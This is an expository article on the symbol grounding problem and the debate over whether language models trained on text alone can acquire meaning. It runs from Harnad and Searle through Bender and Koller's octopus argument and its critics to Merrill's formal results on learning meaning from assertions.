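# The symbol grounding problem and whether training on text alone can produce meaning

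## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem, in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, is the question of how the symbols inside a system can be about things in the world, and not only about other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the name in 1987 for a difficulty in the then-prevailing theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer program does. Language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and produce fluent text, have since revived the problem. In training, such a model processes the word "dog" many times but has no contact with a dog. The modern form of Harnad's question is whether the model's own uses of the word can still be about dogs.

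### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990) gives the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A learner who looks up the character for "zebra" finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". The entry for "horse" is also made up of characters, each defined by still more characters. Harnad compares this search to a merry-go-round because it never leads from the characters to an actual animal.

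Harnad gives the story in two versions. In the first, the learner already speaks another language, and the task is very hard but perhaps possible. Cryptologists do something similar when they decipher an ancient script from word frequencies and guesses about what its writers would have discussed. Harnad thinks they succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world. In the second version, the learner has no language and must learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a computer with only symbols is in the same position. In a footnote, he says the task would be just as impossible if the dictionary were replaced with the entire body of Chinese literature and anything else that people can put into symbols. Such a collection would be close to the training data of a present-day language model. Harnad does not argue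 for this claim separately, and much of the later dispute is about whether he was right.

Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them based only on those shapes. An outsider must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently, reading its strings as descriptions of objects or states of affairs. But the meaning may exist only in the outsider's interpretation, just as the sentences in a book are meaningful only to readers. Harnad asks how a system's meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A state has intrinsic meaning if it means something independently of anyone interpreting it from outside.

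One reply is to connect the computer to the world "in the right way", such as with a camera. Harnad attributes this reply to defenders of the symbolic theory such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and he objects that it only restates the problem. He thinks that picking out the objects that symbols refer to is nearly all that a theory of cognition has to explain. His own solution builds language from a basic set of names that the system can apply using its senses.

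Harnad limited the problem to theories of how minds work, a restriction that later discussions often omit. An engineer who wants an automated dictionary needs it to work, whether or not its symbols have intrinsic meaning. Harnad still expected the lack of grounding to show up in behaviour. He pointed to programs that answered questions about a scene sensibly but then failed to register that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. That expectation has held up less well than his argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Such performance does not settle whether the models' symbols have intrinsic meaning, but it removes one of the easier signs that they lack it.

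### Searle's Chinese room

Harnad took his other illustration from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the characters that come in, and he identifies all of them by shape. His answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything the computer does, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The room adds to the dictionary example a case of perfect performance without understanding. Searle's argument is also broader than Harnad's. He applies it to any program, including one that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker and one that controls a robot using input from a camera, because the man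 in the room would merely receive more symbols. Harnad's target is symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for symbols, and he thinks the problem has a solution. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that Searle asks about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, whereas Harnad asks how symbols inside a system can be meaningful, whether or not the system understands anything.

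Retellings sometimes merge Searle's and Harnad's stories. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, puts a Chinese dictionary inside Searle's room. Searle's man has a finished set of rules and is not trying to learn anything, while Harnad's learner has to get the meaning out of a body of text. The difference matters because a language model in training is much more like the learner.

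### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that training adjusts. Before the network processes a text, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a part of a word such as "-ing", or a punctuation mark. The network then converts each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding.

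The embeddings pass through the layers. In the transformer, the design that almost all current language models use, each layer revises the vector for a token by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. Millière and Buckner give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where this mechanism lets the network link "it" to "class". At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, given all the tokens so far:

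P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In a simplified example, a network trains on the sentence "The dog chased the ball", with each word as one token. To predict the last word, it receives the vectors for "The", "dog", "chased" and "the". It might give "cat" a probability of 0.30 and "ball", the correct token, a probability of 0.05 (the numbers are invented). The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make "ball" more probable. If its probability rises to 0.10, the error falls to about 2.3. The earlier positions also supply corrections, with "dog" as the correct token after "The" and "chased" after "The dog".

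Nothing in this procedure checks whether a dog chased a ball, or whether there was a dog. The network receives tokens, and its output is corrected against another token, which is why Harnad's dictionary seems so apt.

Developers repeat the step across trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. It continues passages plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Any later training is called post-training. Developers typically train the model on example prompts with suitable responses, then adjust it towards the outputs that human raters prefer, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater may prefer an answer because it is true, so the model is no longer corrected only against the next token of an existing text.

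The usual explanation for why predicting tokens should yield anything resembling meaning draws on the distributional hypothesis. This idea from 1950s linguistics, associated with Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, is that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. "Dog" and "puppy" both appear near "leash" and "barked", so a network trained to predict the surrounding words does better if it treats the two alike, and it learns similar vectors for them. Critics accept this but doubt how much it explains. According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), similar distributions can show that two words have similar meanings without showing what those meanings are. A learner could know that two Chinese characters are near-synonyms without knowing that either refers to an animal.

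However, the training procedure alone does not settle the matter. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that because training rewards token prediction, predicting tokens is all the finished model does. The objective shapes the network but does not fully describe what it ends up computing, so researchers have to examine trained models to find out.

### From symbols to vectors

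In his 1990 paper, Harnad counted it as a strength of neural networks that they are not subject to the symbol grounding problem, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. He had in mind networks that learned to name things from sensory input, for example by producing the name "horse" from patterns of light. He did not consider networks whose input consists of words, such as language models, although a literal reading of the paper might seem to exempt them too.

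Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the difficulty as the "vector grounding problem". They grant that vectors differ from the symbols of older programs, because a symbol's shape is arbitrary while the position of a word's vector reflects how people use the word. But a model trained only on text learns about that use only from the word's occurrences among other words, which leaves open how any vector comes to be about a dog. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to their preprint, Harnad argues that vectors are symbols too, because a computer carries out vector algebra by manipulating arbitrarily shaped tokens that could just as well be zeros and ones.

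The leading AI systems of 2026 are no longer text-only. In a Brains Blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have become more multimodal, taking in images or other data besides text, that post-training has become more central to their abilities, and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. Such a system may run code or search a database and receive the result as further input. "Trained on text alone" now describes base models and the models that researchers build for experiments. Those are still the models to study to learn what text contributes by itself, since images and feedback would confuse the result.

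### Five senses of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and some apparent disagreements come from this. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it represents | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and representations from the senses or from action | "Football" and the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kicked ball, the movement of kicking |
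| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and the words "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation of an exchange and another's | A listener asks for an ambiguous remark again in different words, until both take it the same way |
| Epistemic | An expression and an entry in a store of knowledge | MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, matched a patient's symptoms to stored rules about blood infections |

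Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude by elimination that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Relational grounding connects a word only to other words, which is the circularity Harnad objected to. Epistemic grounding connects it to a database, whose entries need meaning just as much as the word did. Communicative grounding helps two speakers agree on what they are talking about, but it presupposes that each speaker's thoughts are already about something. More surprisingly, they also reject sensorimotor grounding, which many people would regard as the obvious answer. It links the representation of a word to a representation of, say, the look of a football, but both are inside the system. One can still ask what makes the second representation a representation of footballs. If the answer is that it resembles them, then the resemblance provides the grounding, rather than the link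 between the two representations. They allow one exception. The meaning of a logical word such as "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, so relations among words could be enough to ground it.

The argument is sound given its definitions, but it depends heavily on them. If sensorimotor grounding is by definition a link between two internal representations, it cannot reach the world on its own. Harnad's 1990 proposal also includes a causal path from the object to the sense organs, and from there to the internal changes left by past dealings with such objects. In the table's terms, his proposal is partly a theory of referential grounding. His 2023 reply confirms this reading, since he agrees that the problem concerns the connection between words and their referents. He adds that a system has this connection only if it can itself recognise and handle the referents of enough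 of its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that bodies or senses are required. They argue that text carries indirect information about the world and that training can select internal states because they carry it. Both sides agree that words must be connected to their referents, but they disagree about whether a connection through other people's words is enough.

Others dispute different parts of the analysis. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant sense but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* treats sensory input as what grounds words, which is close to what most people mean by "grounding". By contrast, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) defends the possibility that meanings are grounded in other symbols, which Harnad's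 dictionary example was designed to exclude.

### Three questions to keep apart

If a language model prints "Paris is the capital of France", one can ask whether the sentence means anything, whether any state inside the model represents Paris, and whether the model understands the sentence. People often discuss all three questions as questions about "meaning", but answering one does not answer the others.

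A language model's outputs might mean something even if the model understands nothing. A railway timetable understands nothing, yet it has meaning and its entries refer to real trains, because of the people who wrote it and the conventions they followed. A model's sentence might have meaning in a similar way, or it might be more like marks that ants happen to leave in sand, which spell a word only for somebody who reads them that way. Which comparison fits better depends largely on one's theory of reference, the relation between a word and the thing it is about.

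Another question is whether a network's internal states, the patterns of activity inside it while it processes text, represent anything. Many scientists and philosophers say that cells in the visual cortex of mammals represent edges, because the cells respond to edges in a scene and later stages of processing use that response. No one supposes that such a cell understands what an edge is. Experiments can address this question more directly than the other two, because researchers can read information from a network's activations and alter them to see how the output changes. Interpreting the results still requires a theory of representation, in particular one that explains what it would mean for an internal state to be wrong about the world.

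Searle asked whether the system understands, which is a more demanding question than the others. Coelho Mollo and Millière set it aside and warn that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Harnad expressed a similar reservation about his own proposal in 1990. A machine that combined a proper symbol system with the ability to identify and describe everything its symbols referred to would have intrinsic meaning by his tests, but he saw no guarantee that he would have captured meaning as a person experiences it.

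## Why do Bender and Koller say that meaning cannot be learned from form?

Harnad claimed in a footnote that a whole literature would teach his learner no more than the dictionary did, but he gave no separate argument. Thirty years later, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave one, applied to language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They were objecting to colleagues who described BERT and GPT-2, leading models of the time, as "understanding" text. "A priori" means that the conclusion is supposed to follow from what the training data contain, before anyone tests a model.

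### Form, conventional meaning and intent

Form, for Bender and Koller, is the observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to convey. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. "It's cold in here" belongs to several pairs, because a speaker may want someone to close a window or may be complaining about the heating. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

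Listeners manage this with the help of conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. A language such as English provides a second set of pairs:

C ⊆ E × S

S is the set of conventional meanings. Bender and Koller require each of these to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, but they do not choose among linguists' theories of what conventional meanings are. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The listener works out the conventional meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent. Sometimes the intent and the conventional meaning differ greatly. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the name refers to a pose with one hand inside the coat.

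Bender and Koller say that a model cannot learn either relation from form. The claim about C matters more for the symbol grounding problem, because C links "coconut" to coconuts no matter who is speaking. One could accept that a model doesn't know what a particular speaker wanted and still think it had learned what "coconut" refers to.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. He also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and treats them as roughly interchangeable. Eventually he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

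At first A only wants to chat about her day, and O does well. Such talk is mainly social, so O's replies only have to fit the conversation, not any facts about the islands. Bender and Koller concede here that a system can be a good chatbot without having learned meaning.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how he gets on with it. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he has seen similar messages containing "mango" and "nail", which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that the reply's meaning comes entirely from her, because she assumes that English sentences come from somebody with something to say and interprets this one accordingly.

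Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller write that he would fail the test at this point if A survived long enough to notice the deception. This stage is meant to show that some requests can't be met with a stock reply, because answering them requires mapping words to things. But they acknowledge that answering A also takes reasoning and inventiveness, so O's failure would not by itself show that he failed because he lacked the mapping.

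### Java code and unlabelled photographs

They therefore add two narrower cases. In one, a model of any kind trains for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It sees only the code, never a program running. In this case, the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller ask the model to execute a program and give the correct output.

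In the other case, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing links any text to any photograph. The model must then answer a question about a picture, such as how many of the dogs are jumping.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and say that this is the point. Anyone who has learned what Java means can run Java, and anyone who has learned what English means can answer questions about a picture. The tests seem unfair because the training data don't include what the code does or what the English refers to, though they seemed more unfair in 2020 than they do now. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a "Statistician Octopus" that matches word embeddings to visual ones without labelled pairs, and other experiments have examined whether models trained on program text track what the programs do.

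### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller do not number their premises, but the reasoning can be set out like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing from the other side of that relation.
3. A learner can acquire a relation only if its data carry enough information about both sides.
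4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information about the other side.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.
6. To reply sensibly to everything that a speaker might bring up, a system must connect words to the world.
7. So a model trained only on form will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test, even one conducted entirely in text.

Steps 1 to 5 concern what there is to learn from. Steps 6 and 7 predict how a model will behave, so a model's behaviour could in principle disprove them. Searle would accept a conclusion like step 5 but reject step 7, because the room in his thought experiment behaves perfectly and understands nothing.

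Bender and Koller seem to have emphasized different parts of the argument. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the dispute, Julian Michael (2020) quotes their comments from the online chat at the conference where they presented the paper. Bender wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from O's input. Koller endorsed the prediction, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form.

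The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that nobody could work out from text what the coconuts and intentions must be like. This is much less obvious than the fact that text contains no coconuts or intentions. Bender and Koller support the premise mainly with the thought experiments, which rely on readers sharing the intuition.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. According to studies they cite, Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a speaker but not from recordings on a screen. Toddlers learn names best when an adult names something that both are paying attention to. These findings are good evidence about children, but they provide little evidence about a learner with a different design and vastly more text. Television is also an awkward example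 because it provides pictures along with the words.

### What they concede

The conclusion applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from photographs paired with text, or from dialogues marked for whether the speakers succeeded, to the extent that such data represent what speakers intend.

Bender and Koller also make an exception for some text-only data. In natural language inference, a standard task in the field, each example gives a passage, a hypothesis and a label such as "entailed" (the hypothesis follows from the passage). The label marks a semantic relation between the two texts, and Bender and Koller allow that this may count as a signal beyond form. They say something similar about "tl;dr", the internet abbreviation that precedes a summary, which users can add to a prompt to make a model summarise. They leave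 open whether the system has learned to spot a relation without understanding the text or whether the cue supplied some of what form lacks.

Another concession damages the Java example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code in which programmers state what output a function should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agree that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret the tests. Michael replies that no special equipment is necessary. Suppose that a program defines a function for doubling numbers and a test in the same file begins

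assertEquals(double(7),

The next token is almost certainly 14. To predict such tokens well across millions of files, a model has to do something close to running the functions. Because the tests are part of the text, predicting it includes interpreting them. The text also contains less direct clues. For example, programmers nearly always look up items in a list by numbers within its length, which limits what the preceding arithmetic can have produced.

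Michael's reply seems right, and it applies beyond Java, because ordinary text is full of passages in which people state a problem and then its answer, or describe an action and then its result. If unit tests count as "partial grounding", as Bender and Koller put it, then a model trained on any large collection of human writing may not be "trained only on form". If they do not count, the Java example fails, because a model could learn to run programs from form. Michael does caution that programmers choose their test cases with habits and biases, and that a model that only observes may be unable to separate those habits from the rules of the language. To tell a cause from something that regularly occurs with it, a learner generally has to intervene and see what changes.

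Bender and Koller's last concession concerns systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Researchers had begun to build such systems, and Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. Both readings are coherent, but the second is available for any task a text-only model masters, so it protects their conclusion but makes it harder to test. Attempts to align languages and senses without paired examples bear on the question of whether text and perception share a structure.

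### Can the missing half be inferred?

Scientists often learn about things that are absent from their data. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects what an observer sees. For instance, a list of numbers might record how many umbrellas are left at a library each day. Somebody who sees the numbers without knowing what they count can still infer that the days fall into two kinds, that each kind tends to last for several days, and how high the numbers run in each. The list does not reveal that one kind of day is rainy, but a single yes-or-no answer, one bit of information, would supply this. With ten hidden states there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to attach the labels, and choosing among them takes about 22 bits, however many years of data went into discovering the states. Michael suggests measuring how much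 a learner has learned by comparing the size of what it learned with the size of the mapping it still lacks.

Michael applies the idea to colour. Suppose that O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the scales are. O then surfaces, and A shows him something light and something dark, and so on for each scale. O can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown him lavender or told him on land what the word means. Michael can say only that O learned the meaning partly underwater and partly on land. Bender said something similar in the conference chat, that once a learner has a "toe hold" somewhere, it could in principle learn much more from the patterns in language.

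Given this admission, the question is how large the toehold must be. If a handful of examples is enough, a learner can get most of the way to meaning through text, and the slogan that form cannot yield meaning is misleading even if it is strictly true. But the example also shows that text does not settle what O's scales describe, since they could fit any domain with the same structure until A points at something. The umbrella example also assumes that the learner already expects two hidden states of a certain kind, which Michael acknowledges is a strong assumption.

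*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a plan for teaching the debate to undergraduates, proposes where such expectations might come from. It compares O to early astronomers, who recorded the motions of the planets long before they knew what caused them. Many theories could fit the records, including Earth-centred ones that became more accurate as astronomers added more circles. Astronomers reached a better theory partly by preferring simplicity. O could likewise consider every theory of the world above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. O might start from fixed points such as the number π, which has the same role in any conversation about circles.

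The proposal weakens premise 4, because it gives a general way for data about one thing to support conclusions about another. But O has less to work with than the astronomers, who were explaining the movements of planets they could already see and point to. O has only other people's remarks. He might arrive at a simple theory that there are things which fall, which people eat and which grow on tall things, but a critic could still ask what makes it a theory of coconuts. Number words may be a special case, since being three is arguably just having a certain place among the numbers.

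The linguist Christopher Potts reached a more optimistic view by another route. In an October 2020 blog post, he granted that language models only process symbols statistically, but did not think this ruled out their achieving understanding. Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* quotes his later view that models seem to be "inducing a mapping from linguistic forms to concepts" like those people have. Such a mapping would resemble C, but would pair forms with concepts. Whether it is C depends on whether a model's concepts are themselves about anything, which is the question Harnad began with. Potts expects the mapping to make models more systematic, though no more trustworthy than people.

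### What became of the prediction

When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 what someone with only sticks should do about a bear, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt featuring a survival expert produced the advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

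The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. Michael reports that in the same year the blogger Gwern Branwen put the prompts to GPT-3, a larger model trained on text alone, which answered the sums correctly and gave reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy points out that Lee and colleagues (2023) later trained even small transformers to add. GPT-2's failures were never strong evidence anyway because, as Michael observes, the model was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a story about a bear is often not good advice. He is equally unimpressed by GPT-3's success, since its training text almost certainly contained official guidance on bears and Branwen had to design the bear prompt carefully.

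By 2026 a reply like GPT-2's would be surprising. The test results that Millière and Buckner report make it unlikely that language models are simply incompetent. When users list some materials and ask an assistant how to build an unfamiliar device, it usually gives sensible steps, though this is not a controlled test, and a device new to the user may not be new to the training data. Building a catapult is in one respect a better test than conversation, because a generous reader can find meaning in "Cool idea", but a badly designed catapult will not throw coconuts however generously its instructions are read. Computer code can be tested in the same way, by running it.

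Success by a current assistant does not directly refute Bender and Koller, because their claim covers only systems trained on string prediction. Current assistants have also had post-training, and many have trained on images. GPT-3 and the small arithmetic models are better tests of the claim, and their results count against the specific forecast about sums. They do not refute the general form of step 7, which is only that *some* test will expose a text-only model, because no list of passed tests can rule that out. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adds that the octopus test, read as a definition of understanding, has the weaknesses of Turing's original imitation game, in which the verdict depends on how things appear to an interrogator.

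Some of Bender and Koller's reasons have suffered along with their prediction. They deny that a network's internal states could amount to communicative intents partly because such states are "insufficient to e.g. correctly build a coconut catapult". That reason fails if a text-only model can explain how to build one. They also argue that no amount of text would be enough, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a finite rule, such as the rule for addition, can yield infinitely many correct answers without memorisation, and the arithmetic results suggest that networks can learn such rules. These failures don't refute the argument about what the data contain, but they remove some of the evidence that made premise 4 seem plausible.

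### Does the definition beg the question?

Critics have objected that Bender and Koller's conclusion is true only by definition, because they define meaning as a link to something outside language and text contains only language. The education researcher Stephen Downes makes this objection in a comment on *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender. He argues that if human thinking takes place in a neural network, it is statistical too, and there is no "magical place where meanings reside". But this doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who expressly allow that a neural network could learn meaning from richer data.

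Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, take the point about definitions further. They say that if "understanding" means knowledge of structure, text is obviously enough, and if it means acting in the world, a system obviously needs motor skills connected to its words. They suspect that much of the dispute comes from using one word for several abilities. They also doubt the octopus story, because an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and a desire for it.

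Bender and Koller anticipated the complaint and say that they made their definition as general as they could, keeping only the idea that meaning links form to something outside language. A purely linguistic substitute, such as a diagram of how the parts of a sentence depend on each other, might be learnable from form. But they regard that as a deeper kind of syntax, and say that equating it with meaning would ignore that people use language to convey intents.

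This is a fair defence of premise 1. Most people think that the meaning of "coconut" involves actual coconuts, and a theory of meaning should account for that. Some philosophers would still disagree, because they hold that a word's meaning consists in the inferences it supports. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate partly by whether they credit models with this inferential kind of meaning or with reference. For anyone who accepts the definition, the charge of begging the question is better directed at premise 4. Bender and Koller need the further claim that the connection between language and things outside it cannot be learned from language alone, and this does not follow from the definition.

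### Stochastic parrots

The argument became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper discusses the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in web text and the difficulty of documenting enormous datasets. On meaning, it relies on the octopus paper's argument that models have no access to meaning because their training data are only form. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely these are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

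"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly adds an account of the reader. People understand each other by keeping track of what the other person believes, intends and already knows. When they read a stranger's text, they build a rough picture of the author in the same way, and they cannot easily stop when the text has no author. Coherence is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". Everyone who reads machine-written text is in the position of the coconut inventor, who accepted a stock reply.

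Bender and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a machine translation error. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent enough to read as something he had meant. They also connect meaning with accountability. In a footnote, they deny that steering a model towards a topic or style gives it communicative intent, and they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

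In the parrot passage, Bender and colleagues also make a claim that goes further than the octopus argument and is easier to test. They say that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world" or any model of the reader's state of mind, again because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But experiments can examine whether a trained network contains a model of some part of the world. The experimental evidence that Bender and colleagues cite concerns earlier systems. BERT, for example, had scored impressively on a test of understanding arguments by relying on telltale words. When researchers added copies of the examples with one part negated, so that those words occurred equally often with right and wrong answers, BERT's score fell to chance. This result is a good reason to be cautious about test scores, but it is weak evidence for a claim about all language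 models because it shows only that one model exploited a flaw in one test.

Bender still holds this view. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that AI is not really intelligent, and in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about the book, she repeats that language models only manipulate form. She says readers find the models convincing because people experience the meaning of a familiar language directly and interpret it by reflex. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that companies deliberately strengthen the illusion, for instance by having chatbots write "I". She also mentions that companies have hired people to write dialogues and answers for the models. This complicates her case by the standards of the 2020 paper, because such examples might carry a signal beyond form.

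In 2020, Bender and Koller expected a text-only system's behaviour to reveal its lack of understanding. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, maintain that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This later position is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument about the training data, but it gives up their prediction, which observation could have confirmed.

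Margaret Mitchell, another author of the parrot paper, defends the phrase more narrowly in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She says it was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that models are intelligent because they produce it. She is right that this does not follow. Harnad's dictionary learner could copy out perfect Chinese sentences without knowing what any of them was about. But the case for meaning in language models can now start from what a system would need to have learned to predict the outcome of a unit test, and from whether researchers can find that knowledge inside the network, rather than from fluency.

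## What has been proved about learning meaning from text?

Michael observed that predicting unit tests well takes something close to running the code. The computer scientist William Merrill and several groups of co-authors have studied mathematically how much a learner could learn about meaning from such clues. Their theorems are about ideal learners, so they do not depend on how good any particular model is. The theorems cover relations between meanings, such as whether two expressions have the same value or whether one sentence follows from another.

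### Learning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from assertions, which are statements in a unit test that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions they expect to hold. English has rough counterparts, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which says that two descriptions refer to the same animal. People are more likely to say this sentence when it is true.

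Merrill and colleagues give their learner much more information than real code, which contains only the assertions that somebody happened to write. The learner can submit any two expressions and any context (the text to the left and right of them) to an "oracle", an imaginary source of correct answers, and is told whether the two have the same value there. The oracle never reveals the values themselves.

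Their standard of success is called emulation, and it involves two machines. The first takes an expression, asks the oracle a finite number of questions, and outputs some representation of the expression. The second has no access to the oracle. It receives two of these representations and a context, and must say whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. It has to be right every time. The same two machines must also work for every language in a given class, because the learner does not know in advance which of them it faces. In symbols, for any expressions e and e′ that are valid in a context κ:

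⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = "same"

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ, μ is the first machine and δ is the second.

### A language the learner can master

A tiny programming language could have four characters: 1, 2, 3 and +. Digits next to each other form an ordinary number, so 12 is twelve. The expression 1+2 has the value three wherever it is valid. A language is "strongly transparent" if each of its expressions has the same value in every context where the expression is valid.

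Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language. In their method, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first (1, 2, 3, +, 11, 12 and so on). It queries the oracle to check whether each string has the same value as the expression being represented, and stops at the first match. It then uses that string's position in the list as the representation.

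For 1+2 and 2+1, the first match is the third string, 3, so both are represented by the number 3. For 2+2 and 3+1, no string of one or two characters has the right value. The first match is 1+3, the 35th string in the list, so both are represented by 35. The second machine then only has to check whether two numbers are equal. The search always ends because the learner eventually reaches the expression itself if nothing earlier matches.

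The result extends to other relations, including entailment, if the oracle answers questions about those relations. The representations then become much larger, because the learner has to store a table of answers that grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

A language model cannot choose its questions in this way. The theorem shows that answers about sameness contain enough information to sort expressions by value, but not that ordinary code contains enough of those answers.

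### A hidden number

Now suppose that programs can also give values to names:

```
x = 2
print x + 1
```

Another program may set x to 3, so the language is no longer strongly transparent. This is not a serious difficulty in itself, because the second machine sees the context and can look up x. The case that Merrill and colleagues construct is harder. They write it in Python, but a simplified version fits the tiny language. Every program compares some number with M, which has one fixed value throughout the language that no program ever displays:

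```
small = (5 < M)
print small
```

Other programs replace 5 with a different number. For each program, the learner must work out whether "small" has the same value as "true". This is easy for anyone who knows M, but the learner knows only that M is some whole number or infinity, and each possible value of M gives a different language in the class.

Suppose M is infinity, and the learner asks about the programs containing 5, 90 and 1,000. The oracle answers "same" each time. It would have given the same three answers if M were 1,001, so the learner produces the same representations in both cases. The second machine therefore gives the same verdict on the program containing 2,000. But 2,000 is less than infinity and not less than 1,001, so the verdict is wrong for one of the two languages. M could always be just above the largest number the learner asked about, so more questions would not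 help, and no pair of machines can emulate the whole class.

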